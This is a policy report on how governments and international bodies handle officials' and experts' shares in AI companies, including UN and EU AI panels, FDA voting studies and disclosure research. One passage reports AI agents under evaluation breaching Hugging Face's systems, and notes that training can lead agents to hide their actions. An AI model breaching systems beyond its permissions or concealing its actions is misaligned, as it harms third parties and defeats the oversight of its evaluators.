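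The Justice Department's opinion may not cover some of the labs. The department did not consider executives' pay packages or RSUs from start-ups, and Company A, unlike OpenAI, is publicly traded. Company A's RSUs vest with continued employment alone, while private companies' RSUs often also require a listing or sale. An OpenAI employee would therefore need more specific advice.

The people likely to use the opinion also differ from those OPM described. OPM told the Justice Department that its typical recruit would be young and relatively inexperienced. But a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would probably apply mainly to the 100 or more managers coming from partner companies (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*). Managers are likely to hold more equity than junior recruits and to have more say over what the government buys.

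Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that section 208 is "where the danger is". Tech Force staff are supposed to help agencies use AI. If someone on leave from OpenAI helps an agency choose a chatbot, almost any choice affects OpenAI, because the agency will buy either OpenAI's product or a competitor's. Painter said the Bush administration would not have allowed staff with AI stock to advise on AI. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company.

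OPM has responded that the alternative would keep good people out. In a post under its director's name in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, the agency argued that almost anyone worth recruiting from the private sector has substantial deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable" (Kupor, 2026). OPM also noted that the opinion binds the whole executive branch, so other agencies can use it for similar schemes.

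An international AI agency could not easily apply this reasoning. The Justice Department was reassured because Company A had many customers and the employee could do little to help it. A frontier developer would deal with an AI regulator constantly, and a single report by an evaluator could help or hurt the developer. The Department also suggested that a company with unusually strong ties to an agency might do better not to send staff there, although it did not think the law required this.

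### Scott Kupor's Robinhood shares

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, owned shares in the share-trading app Robinhood, one of the Tech Force's partner companies. He named it as a partner in a December 2025 interview. In June 2026, he reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of its stock. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026), sent to OPM's inspector general on 21 August, asks whether he broke section 208 or the rule on the appearance of bias.

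Kupor signed an ethics agreement in April 2025 that did not require him to sell the Robinhood shares but included a reminder to recuse himself from matters that affected his investments. An OPM spokesperson had already told the news outlet NOTUS that the ethics review did not require a sale because OPM had no financial relationship with Robinhood. The Office of Government Ethics lists three certificates of divestiture for Kupor in 2025, so he probably sold other assets that year.

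OPM's answer explains the original decision, but Kupor signed the agreement eight months before the Tech Force began. The launch gave OPM a new relationship with Robinhood and about two dozen other companies, so it should have checked his holdings again then. An AI agency should check its officials' holdings every year and whenever it takes on a new task or partner.

It is much less certain that Kupor committed a crime, and the complaint is only a request for an investigation. Tech Force partners provide training and mentors, nominate employees and agree to consider its staff for jobs. It is hard to see how being one of about 25 partners would have the direct and predictable effect on Robinhood's share price that section 208 requires. The appearance of a conflict is easier to see, since a reasonable person might well wonder about an official who promotes a company while owning more than $1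 million of its stock.

CREW also objects that the programme encourages staff to think about their next employer while they work for the government, a conflict that selling shares would not remove.

### The United Kingdom

Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, became the first chair of Britain's AI taskforce in June 2023. He reportedly agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots) or made safety tools for them. It made sense to include the toolmakers because the taskforce might have become their customer.

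Hogarth was also a partner in the investment firm Plural. Selling personal shares doesn't remove a partner's interest in what the firm owns, and Sacks had the same problem with Craft. But under his reported terms, Hogarth dealt with the most direct conflict by selling shares, whereas the White House gave Sacks a waiver and let him keep hundreds of AI-related investments.

The taskforce has since become the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. It is part of a government department, so its permanent staff are civil servants and come under the Civil Service Management Code. They may generally own shares, but they must not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. They must also declare any holdings that their position could help them benefit from, including those of a spouse, partner or child. The department can then tell them to keep the shares,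 sell them or change how they are managed.

The code doesn't ban shares in AI labs outright or set a general deadline for selling them. A manager at the institute could let an evaluator keep £5,000 of Alphabet stock but work only on other companies' models, and order a colleague with £5 million of Anthropic stock to sell. This flexibility is useful when a lock-up prevents someone from selling. But how an evaluator is treated depends heavily on the manager, and the public may never learn what the manager decided.

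## What do international organizations require of their staff and outside experts?

Most international organizations handle their staff's shares much as the British civil service does. Staff confidentially report what they own, an ethics office advises them on conflicts, and the public rarely learns what the advice was. The rules for outside experts vary much more. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes its experts' declarations of interests, whereas the UN's AI panel included no declarations in its first report in July 2026.

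### United Nations staff

The UN's Staff Regulations forbid staff to hold a financial interest in a business if they or the business could benefit from that interest because of their UN position. The UN has no general list of banned shares, so a UN translator could own $1 million of Anthropic stock, but an official who wrote safety standards for Anthropic probably could not.

Under the Staff Rules, officials whose work involves a company they partly own must tell the Secretary-General the size of their stake. They must then sell it or withdraw from that work, unless the Secretary-General authorizes something else. An AI evaluator who withdrew would leave much of the work to colleagues.

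Only some staff have to report their investments every year. The United Nations' *Public Disclosure* page lists everyone at D-1, the lowest director grade, and above, along with procurement officers, people who manage UN investments, anyone with direct access to confidential procurement or investment information, and the staff of the Ethics Office. Most AI evaluators would probably be below director grade, so an agency that copied this list would have to add evaluators and inspectors to learn what shares they hold. The UN already includes procurement officers of any grade, presumably because even a junior one can steer money to a company.

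The UN Ethics Office's *United Nations Financial Disclosure Programme Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that filers must list each asset worth at least $10,000, which is about 120 Anthropic shares at the offer price, and all their stock options regardless of value. Listing every option makes sense because options can gain value quickly. But filers don't have to state how much anything is worth, so a reviewer who sees "Anthropic stock" can't tell whether the official has $10,000 or $20 million of it without asking. The threshold also applies to each asset separately, so an official with $9,000 of stock in each of five AI developers could leave out all $45,000.

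Staff file their disclosures each March for the previous calendar year. If an official bought shares in January 2027, the UN might not learn of the purchase until March 2028, whereas a senior US official would have to report it within 45 days. New recruits report on the twelve months before they joined, including assets they have since sold. An Anthropic researcher who sold all their shares in the company in December and started work in January would still have to list them. That record would help the agency respond if someone later found the researcher's name on an old list of shareholders.

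The UN asks for less information about blind trusts than the US does. A UN official who benefits from a blind trust reports only its manager's name and contact details. An official who had put $20 million of Anthropic stock into one would still know what went in, but a year or two later the stock might not appear on the disclosure form.

Filers also report the assets of their spouse and dependent children. If a spouse refuses to share the details, the filer must explain the refusal to the Ethics Office, which decides whether the explanation is reasonable. An AI agency would need a stricter rule for an evaluator whose spouse worked at OpenAI.

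An outside contractor reviews the United Nations' financial disclosure forms. In 2007 it was the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to UN News' *Secretary-General makes public his financial disclosure statement*. Large accounting firms also work for technology companies, so an AI agency would have to check its reviewer for conflicts too. The United Nations had 4,573 files to review in the 2013 cycle. The programme had grown a good deal since the rules in United Nations (1999), which required statements only from assistant secretaries-general and above and set a threshold of $25,000 per asset.

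When the review reveals a conflict, the Ethics Office advises the official on how to manage it. The Secretary-General, not the office, decides on discipline.

Only the contractor and designated Ethics Office staff normally see the forms. The Secretary-General encourages the most senior officials to publish a summary, but they can refuse, and the UN's 2025 list gives details only for participants who chose to disclose them. The UN defends this partly on security grounds, because some staff come from or work in dangerous places. Security is a good reason not to publish the bank accounts of an envoy in a war zone, but a much weaker reason to let the head of an AI regulator keep shares in AI companies secret. An agency could publish those holdings while leaving out houses and savings.

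### Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

The staff regulations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly bar staff from having financial interests that they could benefit from through their position. Its founding statute also forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency or to reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. The IAEA does not seem to have a public list of prohibited companies like the one the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, maintains for its own staff.

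This difference is understandable because NRC decisions are much more likely than IAEA inspections to move a share price. The NRC decides whether a particular company may run a reactor, while IAEA inspectors mainly check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency might copy the IAEA's inspections, but if it also approved individual companies' models, the NRC's financial rules would suit it better.

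Chemical weapons inspectors visit privately owned factories, where they see commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires staff of the organization that enforces it to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A similar agreement would be useful for AI inspectors, but they could keep a secret and still trade on it, so their agency would also need a rule on trading.

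### Outside experts on health, climate and medicines

International organizations can't treat outside experts quite like staff, because most of the experts keep their main jobs. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares how three organizations publish experts' interests. The table adds the main points of each organization's policy.

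| | World Health Organization (WHO) | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts declare | Paid work, research funding, patents and investments of more than $5,000 in related companies | Professional roles and any significant, relevant financial interests | Jobs, consultancies, shares, patents, research roles and grants, with some questions about close family |
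| What the public can see | Members' interests, ahead of meetings and reports | Not the individual forms | Each expert's form, in a searchable database |
| What owning shares leads to | Anything from full participation, with the interest disclosed, to exclusion | Nothing automatic, but a serious conflict can end a person's role | Current shares in a drug company generally rule out committee membership |
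| Who decides | WHO's own staff | A standing committee for the panel's leaders, and working-group leaders for authors | The EMA's own staff |

The EMA is strictest about shares, probably because it has the most direct influence over companies. Its committees recommend whether a medicine should go on sale in the European Union, and the European Commission usually follows the recommendation. The IPCC summarizes climate research and does not license products. An expert with $20,000 of stock in an affected company would have to sell it to join an EMA committee, but might well be able to keep it as an IPCC author after declaring it in confidence.

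At the EMA, selling shares generally ends the bar on an expert who held them immediately. A former job in the industry can restrict an expert for years, and senior work on a medicine can permanently bar them from assessing it. An AI agency could make the same distinction between an evaluator who once owned Alphabet stock and one who helped train the Gemini model under review.

Both the EMA and the IPCC can use experts they would otherwise have to exclude. The EMA can invite someone with a conflict as an "expert witness", who answers the committee's questions but takes no part in its conclusions or votes. An AI agency could do the same with a researcher who had helped build a model and still owned shares in the developer. The researcher could explain how the model worked and leave before the panel decided whether it was safe. The agency would still have to watch for slanted testimony.

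The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets an author with a conflict of interest stay if the author's contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict. The IPCC must then publish the conflict and its reasons for accepting it. This exception covers only authors and the editors who oversee reviews of their drafts, not the IPCC's leaders.

The IPCC was founded in 1988 but did not approve its conflict of interest policy until November 2011, according to the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024). Governments have amended the policy three times since.

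### The UN's AI panel

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 for three-year terms. Like the IPCC, the panel summarizes research. It can't license or ban an AI model, so a member who owns shares in an AI developer has far less power over their value than a regulator would.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does write about individual companies, however. In September it published a brief on AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI that had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel said in the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that basic cybersecurity practices had been "overlooked" and that current training methods can lead agents to hide what they do.

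Findings like these could affect members' employers in different ways. The panel includes an employee of Google, which competes with OpenAI, and an employee of Microsoft, which competes with OpenAI but also owns a large stake in it. The press release does not mention whether any member stood aside from the brief.

The UN General Assembly resolution that founded the UN's AI panel, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires nominees to fully disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones. Appointees must keep disclosing them. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, António Guterres said that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, so officials there have presumably read the members' declarations.

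The resolution sets no threshold for shares and doesn't assign anyone to judge whether a member has a conflict of interest. It requires donations to the panel to be public, which would include a government's payment for a member's flight. But it doesn't require the UN to publish members' declarations, so their investments can stay private.

The resolution allows no more than two panel members with the same employer or other affiliation, but it does not restrict members' investments. The limit prevents a single company, such as Google, from filling the panel, though in principle all forty members could come from twenty AI companies.

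The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page gives the members' jobs but not their investments. It lists one member each from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, presumably the four that Oweke counted at large US technology companies. A fifth works at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own language models, and several others have founded or co-founded AI companies. The members at Google, Microsoft and Meta may well own stock in their employers. That would not be improper, but outsiders can't check how much they own. Outsiders know even less about the investments of the professors, any of whom could have bought Nvidia shares years ago.

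The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states in its first report that its members are "experts on mission", a UN legal status, and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise helps against pressure from an employer but does little about shares, because members who hold them have a financial interest in the price rising even if nobody instructs them.

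A week after the report came out, Tucker and colleagues criticized it for including no declarations of individual members' interests and for naming the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving the amounts or any conditions. They said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they wanted the panel to publish every member's declaration. They thought disclosure alone would be insufficient, so they also called for a standing committee on conflicts, with rules on recusal.

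The criticism is accurate, though keeping individual forms confidential is not unusual, and the IPCC does it too. More importantly, anyone can read the IPCC's policy and find out who decides what counts as a conflict, whereas the AI panel's report included no such policy and named no such committee. As Oweke notes, governments left the panel to write its own procedures, and it had only about three months between its first meeting and its first report. That excuse will be much weaker by the next annual report, due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

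Tucker and colleagues disclosed their own interests at the end of the article. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take these interests into account when they weigh the criticism, but they cannot do the same with the panel's report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have replied to the article directly. Its *FAQ* says that members must disclose any interests that could create a conflict, and that the UN does not review or approve their findings. The lack of UN review partly answers Tucker and colleagues' separate concern about political influence over the panel's work. The *FAQ* doesn't explain why the declarations are private or what happens when one reveals a problem.

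The UN has since acknowledged "conflicts" in response to a related complaint, according to Ahmed's (2026) September report, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic Funders*. Ties to a company's funders need not involve shares, so a form that asked only about a member's own assets could miss them.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has a separate scientific panel to help enforce its AI Act. According to the European Commission's (2025) call for experts, the panel's tasks include advising on which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Developers of those models have extra legal duties, such as testing them for serious dangers and reporting incidents. A panel member with shares in a developer could therefore have a financial interest in how the EU classifies that developer's model.

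The rules for the European Commission's panel are stricter than the UN's. Under Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which set up the panel (European Commission, 2025), experts should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and should declare their interests publicly. They submit a declaration when they apply, then update it before appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can dismiss experts who don't comply.

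The requirement to update the form would matter for AI researchers, whose equity can change a lot in a year. If OpenAI bought a start-up that a panel member had co-founded, and paid in stock in April, the member would have to report the change then. A UN official in the same position might not have to report it until the following March.

Requiring experts to be independent of every AI provider is a demanding standard, and it covers shares in a rival of the company under review. An expert with Anthropic stock could not argue that the stock was irrelevant to a decision about Google. But the standard is vague, because almost every large company now provides some kind of AI system. An expert with a few shares in a bank that sells an AI chatbot might not know whether the rule applied to them. A de minimis threshold, which exempts small holdings, would give a clearer answer.

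The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that even careful management of conflicts of interest won't be enough. It says AI companies have spent so heavily on think tanks and universities that the European Commission can't "actively manage" the panel's conflicts in the way the AI Act requires. The council also says in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) that the panel should avoid even the appearance of a conflict. But if industry money has spread as far as the council believes, a ban on all industry ties would exclude many academics as well as company employees.

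The council's legal warning is more persuasive. The council predicted that AI companies would successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not impartial, and pointed to a recent pharmaceuticals case. This was presumably the March 2024 judgment on Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal to license it because an expert the EMA had consulted was also the lead investigator for a rival product. The company did not have to prove that the expert had actually been biased. An AI developer could make a similar argument if an expert who owned shares in a competitor had advised that the developer's model posed a systemic risk.

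### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, also summarizes research for governments. Its main safeguard is that the independent experts who write it have full discretion over its content. There does not seem to be a public rule on whether they may own equity in AI labs.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (interim edition, 2024) credits a secretariat at Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Any civil servants in the secretariat came under the British rules on shares, so they may have faced stricter rules than the authors they supported.

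### What an international body cannot do

A US official who works on a matter that affects their own shares can go to prison. No comparable criminal law applies generally to the staff of international organizations. UN officials have immunity from prosecution for their official acts unless the Secretary-General waives it, and a waiver would achieve little if no national law made the conduct a crime. Insider trading is a crime in many countries, but those laws don't cover an official who holds shares in a company and votes on its licence without trading on confidential information.

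An international agency can dismiss the official, but this may be a weak threat to someone with a large stake. In the earlier example, voting to delay a model cost an expert with $20 million of stock the equivalent of about three and a half years of a top UN official's net base salary. If the expert had less time than that left on the contract, preventing the delay to protect the shares would save them more money than they would lose, even if the agency found out and dismissed them at once. Disgrace might well be a better deterrent than the lost salary, but only if the agency publishes what happened.

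The agency would also have trouble finding undisclosed shares. A national government can use its courts to get records from a bank or a company, but an international agency has to rely on its staff to supply their own documents unless member states or the developers agree to help. It can ask a recruit for a brokerage statement, but it could easily miss an account the recruit never mentions.

UN staff can challenge decisions about their employment, including orders to sell shares, in the UN's own tribunals. An agency that wanted to require divestment should therefore put that power in its staff rules before it hires anyone. It also couldn't offer recruits the tax deferral that US officials can get on a forced sale.

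Companies, however, have less power to challenge an international agency. The UN is generally immune from suits in national courts, so a developer that lost a decision because of a biased expert might have no court to appeal to. This immunity would protect the agency from nuisance lawsuits, but it would also remove the pressure that the Hopveus judgment put on the EMA. The agency might need an independent appeals body to restore that pressure.

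Governments' influence over appointments may be the hardest limit to remove. In February, the General Assembly approved the AI panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Ukraine, which abstained, had raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The Assembly appointed all 40 anyway. The resolution that created the panel has no procedure for removing a member, so it is unclear what the co-chairs could do if a conflict emerged later.

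The IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention also let a state refuse particular inspectors. If an AI agency had the same rule, a government could turn away a former Anthropic researcher even if they had sold every share.

National governments nominate most members of the EMA's main committee on human medicines, but the EMA checks members' declarations of interests and can restrict what they work on. An AI agency could do the same if its founding treaty gave it that power. Otherwise, a government could send a delegate who owned $20 million of stock in a developer, and the agency's staff could do little except ask the delegate to step out of the discussion.

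## Do financial interests change expert judgement, and does disclosure help?

Rules that make officials sell shares or stand aside are based on the idea that money can change an expert's judgement. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on the committees of outside experts that advise the FDA, the US drug regulator, on new medicines. Members vote in public, and an official announces their financial ties before the meeting, so anyone can compare their votes with their ties. The largest study suggests that a tie to the drug's maker makes a favourable vote somewhat more likely, at least when the expert has no ties to its competitors. There is much less evidence about experts with tens of millions of dollars at stake, because the FDA kept people with large shareholdings off the committees.

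### Votes on new drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over poor disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial tie, most often consulting work or an investment. There were only 22 recusals in the four years.

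Only 76 of the meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. The researchers compared voters with and without ties at the same meeting, so both groups were judging the same drug. Voters with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to support the drug. Lurie and colleagues argued that this much bias "would never be tolerated in a jury", although Lurie later called the relationship "small" in testimony for CSPI (2024), another consumer group.

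Voters with a tie to a competitor were 20% more likely to support the drug, even though its approval would presumably hurt that competitor. Voters with a tie to the drug's own maker were 26% less likely to support it, but this figure came from only 11 meetings, and the true effect could have been anywhere from 61% less likely to 39% more likely.

The FDA took the competitor result as evidence that members vote against their own financial interests. Lurie and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that people who work with any drug company tend to be friendlier to the whole industry. The FDA then paid for a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which added meetings up to early 2008 and committees on medical devices and biological products. The study found no evidence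 that having a financial interest made members more likely to vote in favour of that interest.

Pham-Kanter (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The study separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to competitors. The table compares each group's odds of a favourable vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) with those of members who had no ties. The percentages come from The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), which put the average for all members at 52%.

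| Member's ties | Odds of a vote for the drug | Chance of a vote for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Any tie, to the maker only | 1.49 times as high | 63% |
| A seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | 4.97 times as high | 84% |
| Ties to both the maker and its competitors | 1.16 times as high, which could easily be chance | No clear difference |

Shares made up a quarter of the ties in this study. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that members who owned part of a drug's maker and had no stake in its competitors were also more likely to vote for the drug. Pham-Kanter later told a conference that an advisory role or an ownership stake raised the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to 85%, according to the medical news outlet AJMC. The published study's summary gives an effect that large only for advisory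 boards, so the effect of shares alone may be smaller.

### Would excluding these members have changed the result?

Lurie and colleagues removed the votes of everyone with a financial tie and recounted. The recount lowered support for the drug under review at 31 meetings and raised it at eight, but it never changed the committee's recommendation.

Some rough arithmetic shows why. A typical meeting had about 13 voters, and at meetings on specific products 23% of them had ties, or about three people. Even if all three had ties only to the drug's maker, Pham-Kanter's figures imply that their ties would add very little:

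3 × (0.63 − 0.52) = 0.33 votes

A difference of a third of a vote changes the outcome only when a committee is almost evenly split, but financial ties can have a much larger effect. In 2005, a committee considered three painkillers with suspected safety problems. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of those who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting became well known because the split was so wide, so it is not typical.

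An AI agency might have fewer than 13 voters. If one evaluator decided alone whether a model passed, nobody could outvote them, and the full 11-point bias would carry over to the decision. Larger panels would therefore give some protection against conflicts the agency had missed.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

Members who had received speaking or similar fees from both a drug's maker and its competitors were less likely to vote for the drug than members with no ties, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund. Their incentives may partly cancel out, because they could lose something whichever way the vote goes. They may also be the specialists whom every company wants to hire, rather than loyal supporters of one.

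Diversification works less well for lab equity. Suppose an expert owns $1 million of Anthropic stock and $1 million of OpenAI stock. If the agency delays an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's shares fall by 3% while OpenAI's rise by 1%, the expert loses $20,000 instead of the $30,000 they would have lost on the Anthropic stock alone. But if the agency tightens a safety threshold and both stocks fall by 3%, the expert loses $60,000. Owning shares in several labs reduces the conflict in decisions about one company but increases it in decisions about the whole industry. An agency that writes safety standards shouldn't treat a balanced portfolio of lab shares as harmless.

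### Are experts with ties better informed?

Companies try to hire people who know the subject, so a financial tie may be a sign of expertise. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that FDA committee members with industry ties published more and won more government research grants. They used a statistical model to separate skill from bias, and found that ties were associated with more of both. In their model, removing the ties only slightly changed the chance of a vote for a drug.

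In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) tried to measure the quality of members' votes by comparing them with the FDA's final decisions. Among drugs the FDA approved, members with financial ties were about 40% less likely than other members to have opposed approval. A member who voted for every drug would get a perfect score on this measure, although the report found no sign that members with ties favoured approval more overall. A more serious weakness is that the FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides, so its decision is not an independent check on that advice. The institute that published the report also had a Pfizer lawyer on the board that reviews its work.

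Cooper and Golec (2019) found that the link between FDA panel members' financial ties and their votes depended on how ties were counted. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but less likely under a broader one. Cooper and Golec also report that after Congress passed a law in 2007 that effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased, which was the opposite of what critics of the old system would have expected. Other things may have changed after 2007, but an agency can't assume that removing experts with shares will make a panel stricter.

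Experts may also acquire a financial interest because of what they already believe. A doctor who thinks a drug works is more likely to agree to advise its maker. A researcher may have joined Anthropic because they thought its models were safer than the alternatives, and would probably vote for those models even after selling every share. To the extent that prior belief explains the votes, divestment would make the panel look more independent without changing its decisions. Properly separating the effects of belief and money would require giving committee members shares at random, which regulators are unlikely to try.

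Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The results were much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings, where speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Some of this is surely selection, because companies have little reason to pay for critics to attend, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a company had flown a speaker to the meeting. An AI agency that held open hearings should ask speakers who paid for their travel, even if they have no vote.

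### How advisers and listeners react to disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest response to financial ties that might bias experts, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can make advice worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose the incentive, they exaggerated more, and listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

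Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel that they have given fair warning and are now free to push their own interests. They may also expect listeners to discount the advice, and exaggerate to compensate.

Disclosure can make the listener's estimate less accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a jar holds $18. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $20, the listener takes off $1, and the estimate is $19. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the listener, who is more suspicious, takes off $3. The estimate is then $21, which is further from the truth.

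Other experiments have also found that advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Medical Xpress (2014) describes one with 97 pairs of people, in which one person advised a partner, who could see only a small part of a grid, on how many dots it contained. A direct replication that used house prices also found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but it found little or no sign that disclosure affected the listeners' accuracy. At least one experiment on financial advice found no extra exaggeration.

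Concern for reputation doesn't necessarily prevent self-serving advice. In a coin-jar experiment that Deck and Tracy report in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers who had to think about their reputations with clients gave less self-serving advice, but only when they did not have to disclose their conflict of interest.

Listeners in these games were mostly amateurs, but an experiment reported in Lab Manager's *Study* suggests that experts may not use disclosures any better. Scientists who reviewed papers for a journal mostly gave the same assessments whether or not they saw the authors' conflicts of interest. They may have judged the work on its merits, or they may not have known how much to mark it down. An AI panel that learned that a colleague owned $2 million of OpenAI stock wouldn't know how much to discount the colleague's opinion, because the disclosure doesn't show how much the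 stock has changed it.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in six experiments that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but could feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would hurt the adviser's interests. This could plausibly happen on a small panel whose members know one another. Honest advisers can also lose out. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) found in six experiments with 1,766 participants that disclosure could damage trust even when the advice was good.

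### When disclosure works better

Disclosure is more useful when advisers can get rid of a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), some advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Having to disclose conflicts made them more likely to avoid one, since they could then truthfully declare that they had none. This suggests that a public register would change the behaviour of a Google researcher, who can sell Alphabet stock within days, more than that of a former Anthropic researcher, who must keep their shares until a lock-up ends.

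In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. An AI agency could ask an evaluator without shares to write a separate assessment, and give the panel both assessments at once. The pressure that Sah and colleagues found was weaker when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict and when listeners could decide in private. An ethics officer could therefore announce a member's holdings, and the panel could vote by secret ballot, although outsiders would then find it harder to check who voted for what.

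Lab experiments may not predict how disclosure would work in an agency. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experimental results conflict, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain has a reputational stake in the original finding, but the argument is reasonable, because a biased safety evaluation is more likely to contain a generous reading of an ambiguous test than a plain lie.

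In most of these experiments, disclosure serves as a warning to the person who receives the advice. A confidential report to an ethics office works differently, because the office can move officials to another case or order them to sell their shares. The experiments are therefore a poor reason to abolish disclosure forms, though they are a good reason not to rely on a published form alone. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues for policies that resolve conflicts instead of just revealing them. But there is little evidence that the alternatives work. Graham and colleagues (2025) call for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure, and the studies of FDA committees don't test whether members voted differently after selling their shares.

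### Industry money and research conclusions

An AI agency would rely on published research as well as votes, and in medicine, money is more strongly linked to research conclusions than to votes. A 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded drug and device studies were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions.

Gaps can be much larger on individual topics. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research reviews on sugary drinks and weight gain, in which reviewers with financial ties to industry were five times more likely to report no link. It also describes a study of articles on rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug suspected of raising the risk of heart attacks. Authors who recommended the drug were 4.3 times more likely to have financial conflicts than those who opposed it.

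The rosiglitazone figure starts with the authors' opinions and then counts their financial ties, which shows how hard it is to tell whether the opinion or the tie came first. Funding also differs from share ownership in the control it gives. A company that pays for a trial can influence the choice of comparison drug or decide not to publish a disappointing result. An official who holds shares has a motive to do such things but usually lacks the control. An AI agency should worry about both motive and control when a developer pays for the safety tests of its own model.

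### Conflicts of interest in AI research

Research on AI has so far measured industry ties better than their effects. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, studied 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author listed a company affiliation, and 27.65% of the papers met that definition. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. It was 35% at EMNLP, a leading conference, and 18% at workshops.

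That definition is both too broad and too narrow for questions about lab equity. It includes a Meta researcher who lists Meta as an employer, even on a paper about medieval Latin, but excludes a professor who lists only a university and owns $5 million of Nvidia stock. Bosten and Kleinberg did not test whether papers with industry authors reached different conclusions, and they say that a conflict isn't necessarily a problem. They suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would help to separate the effect of the job from opinions they already held.

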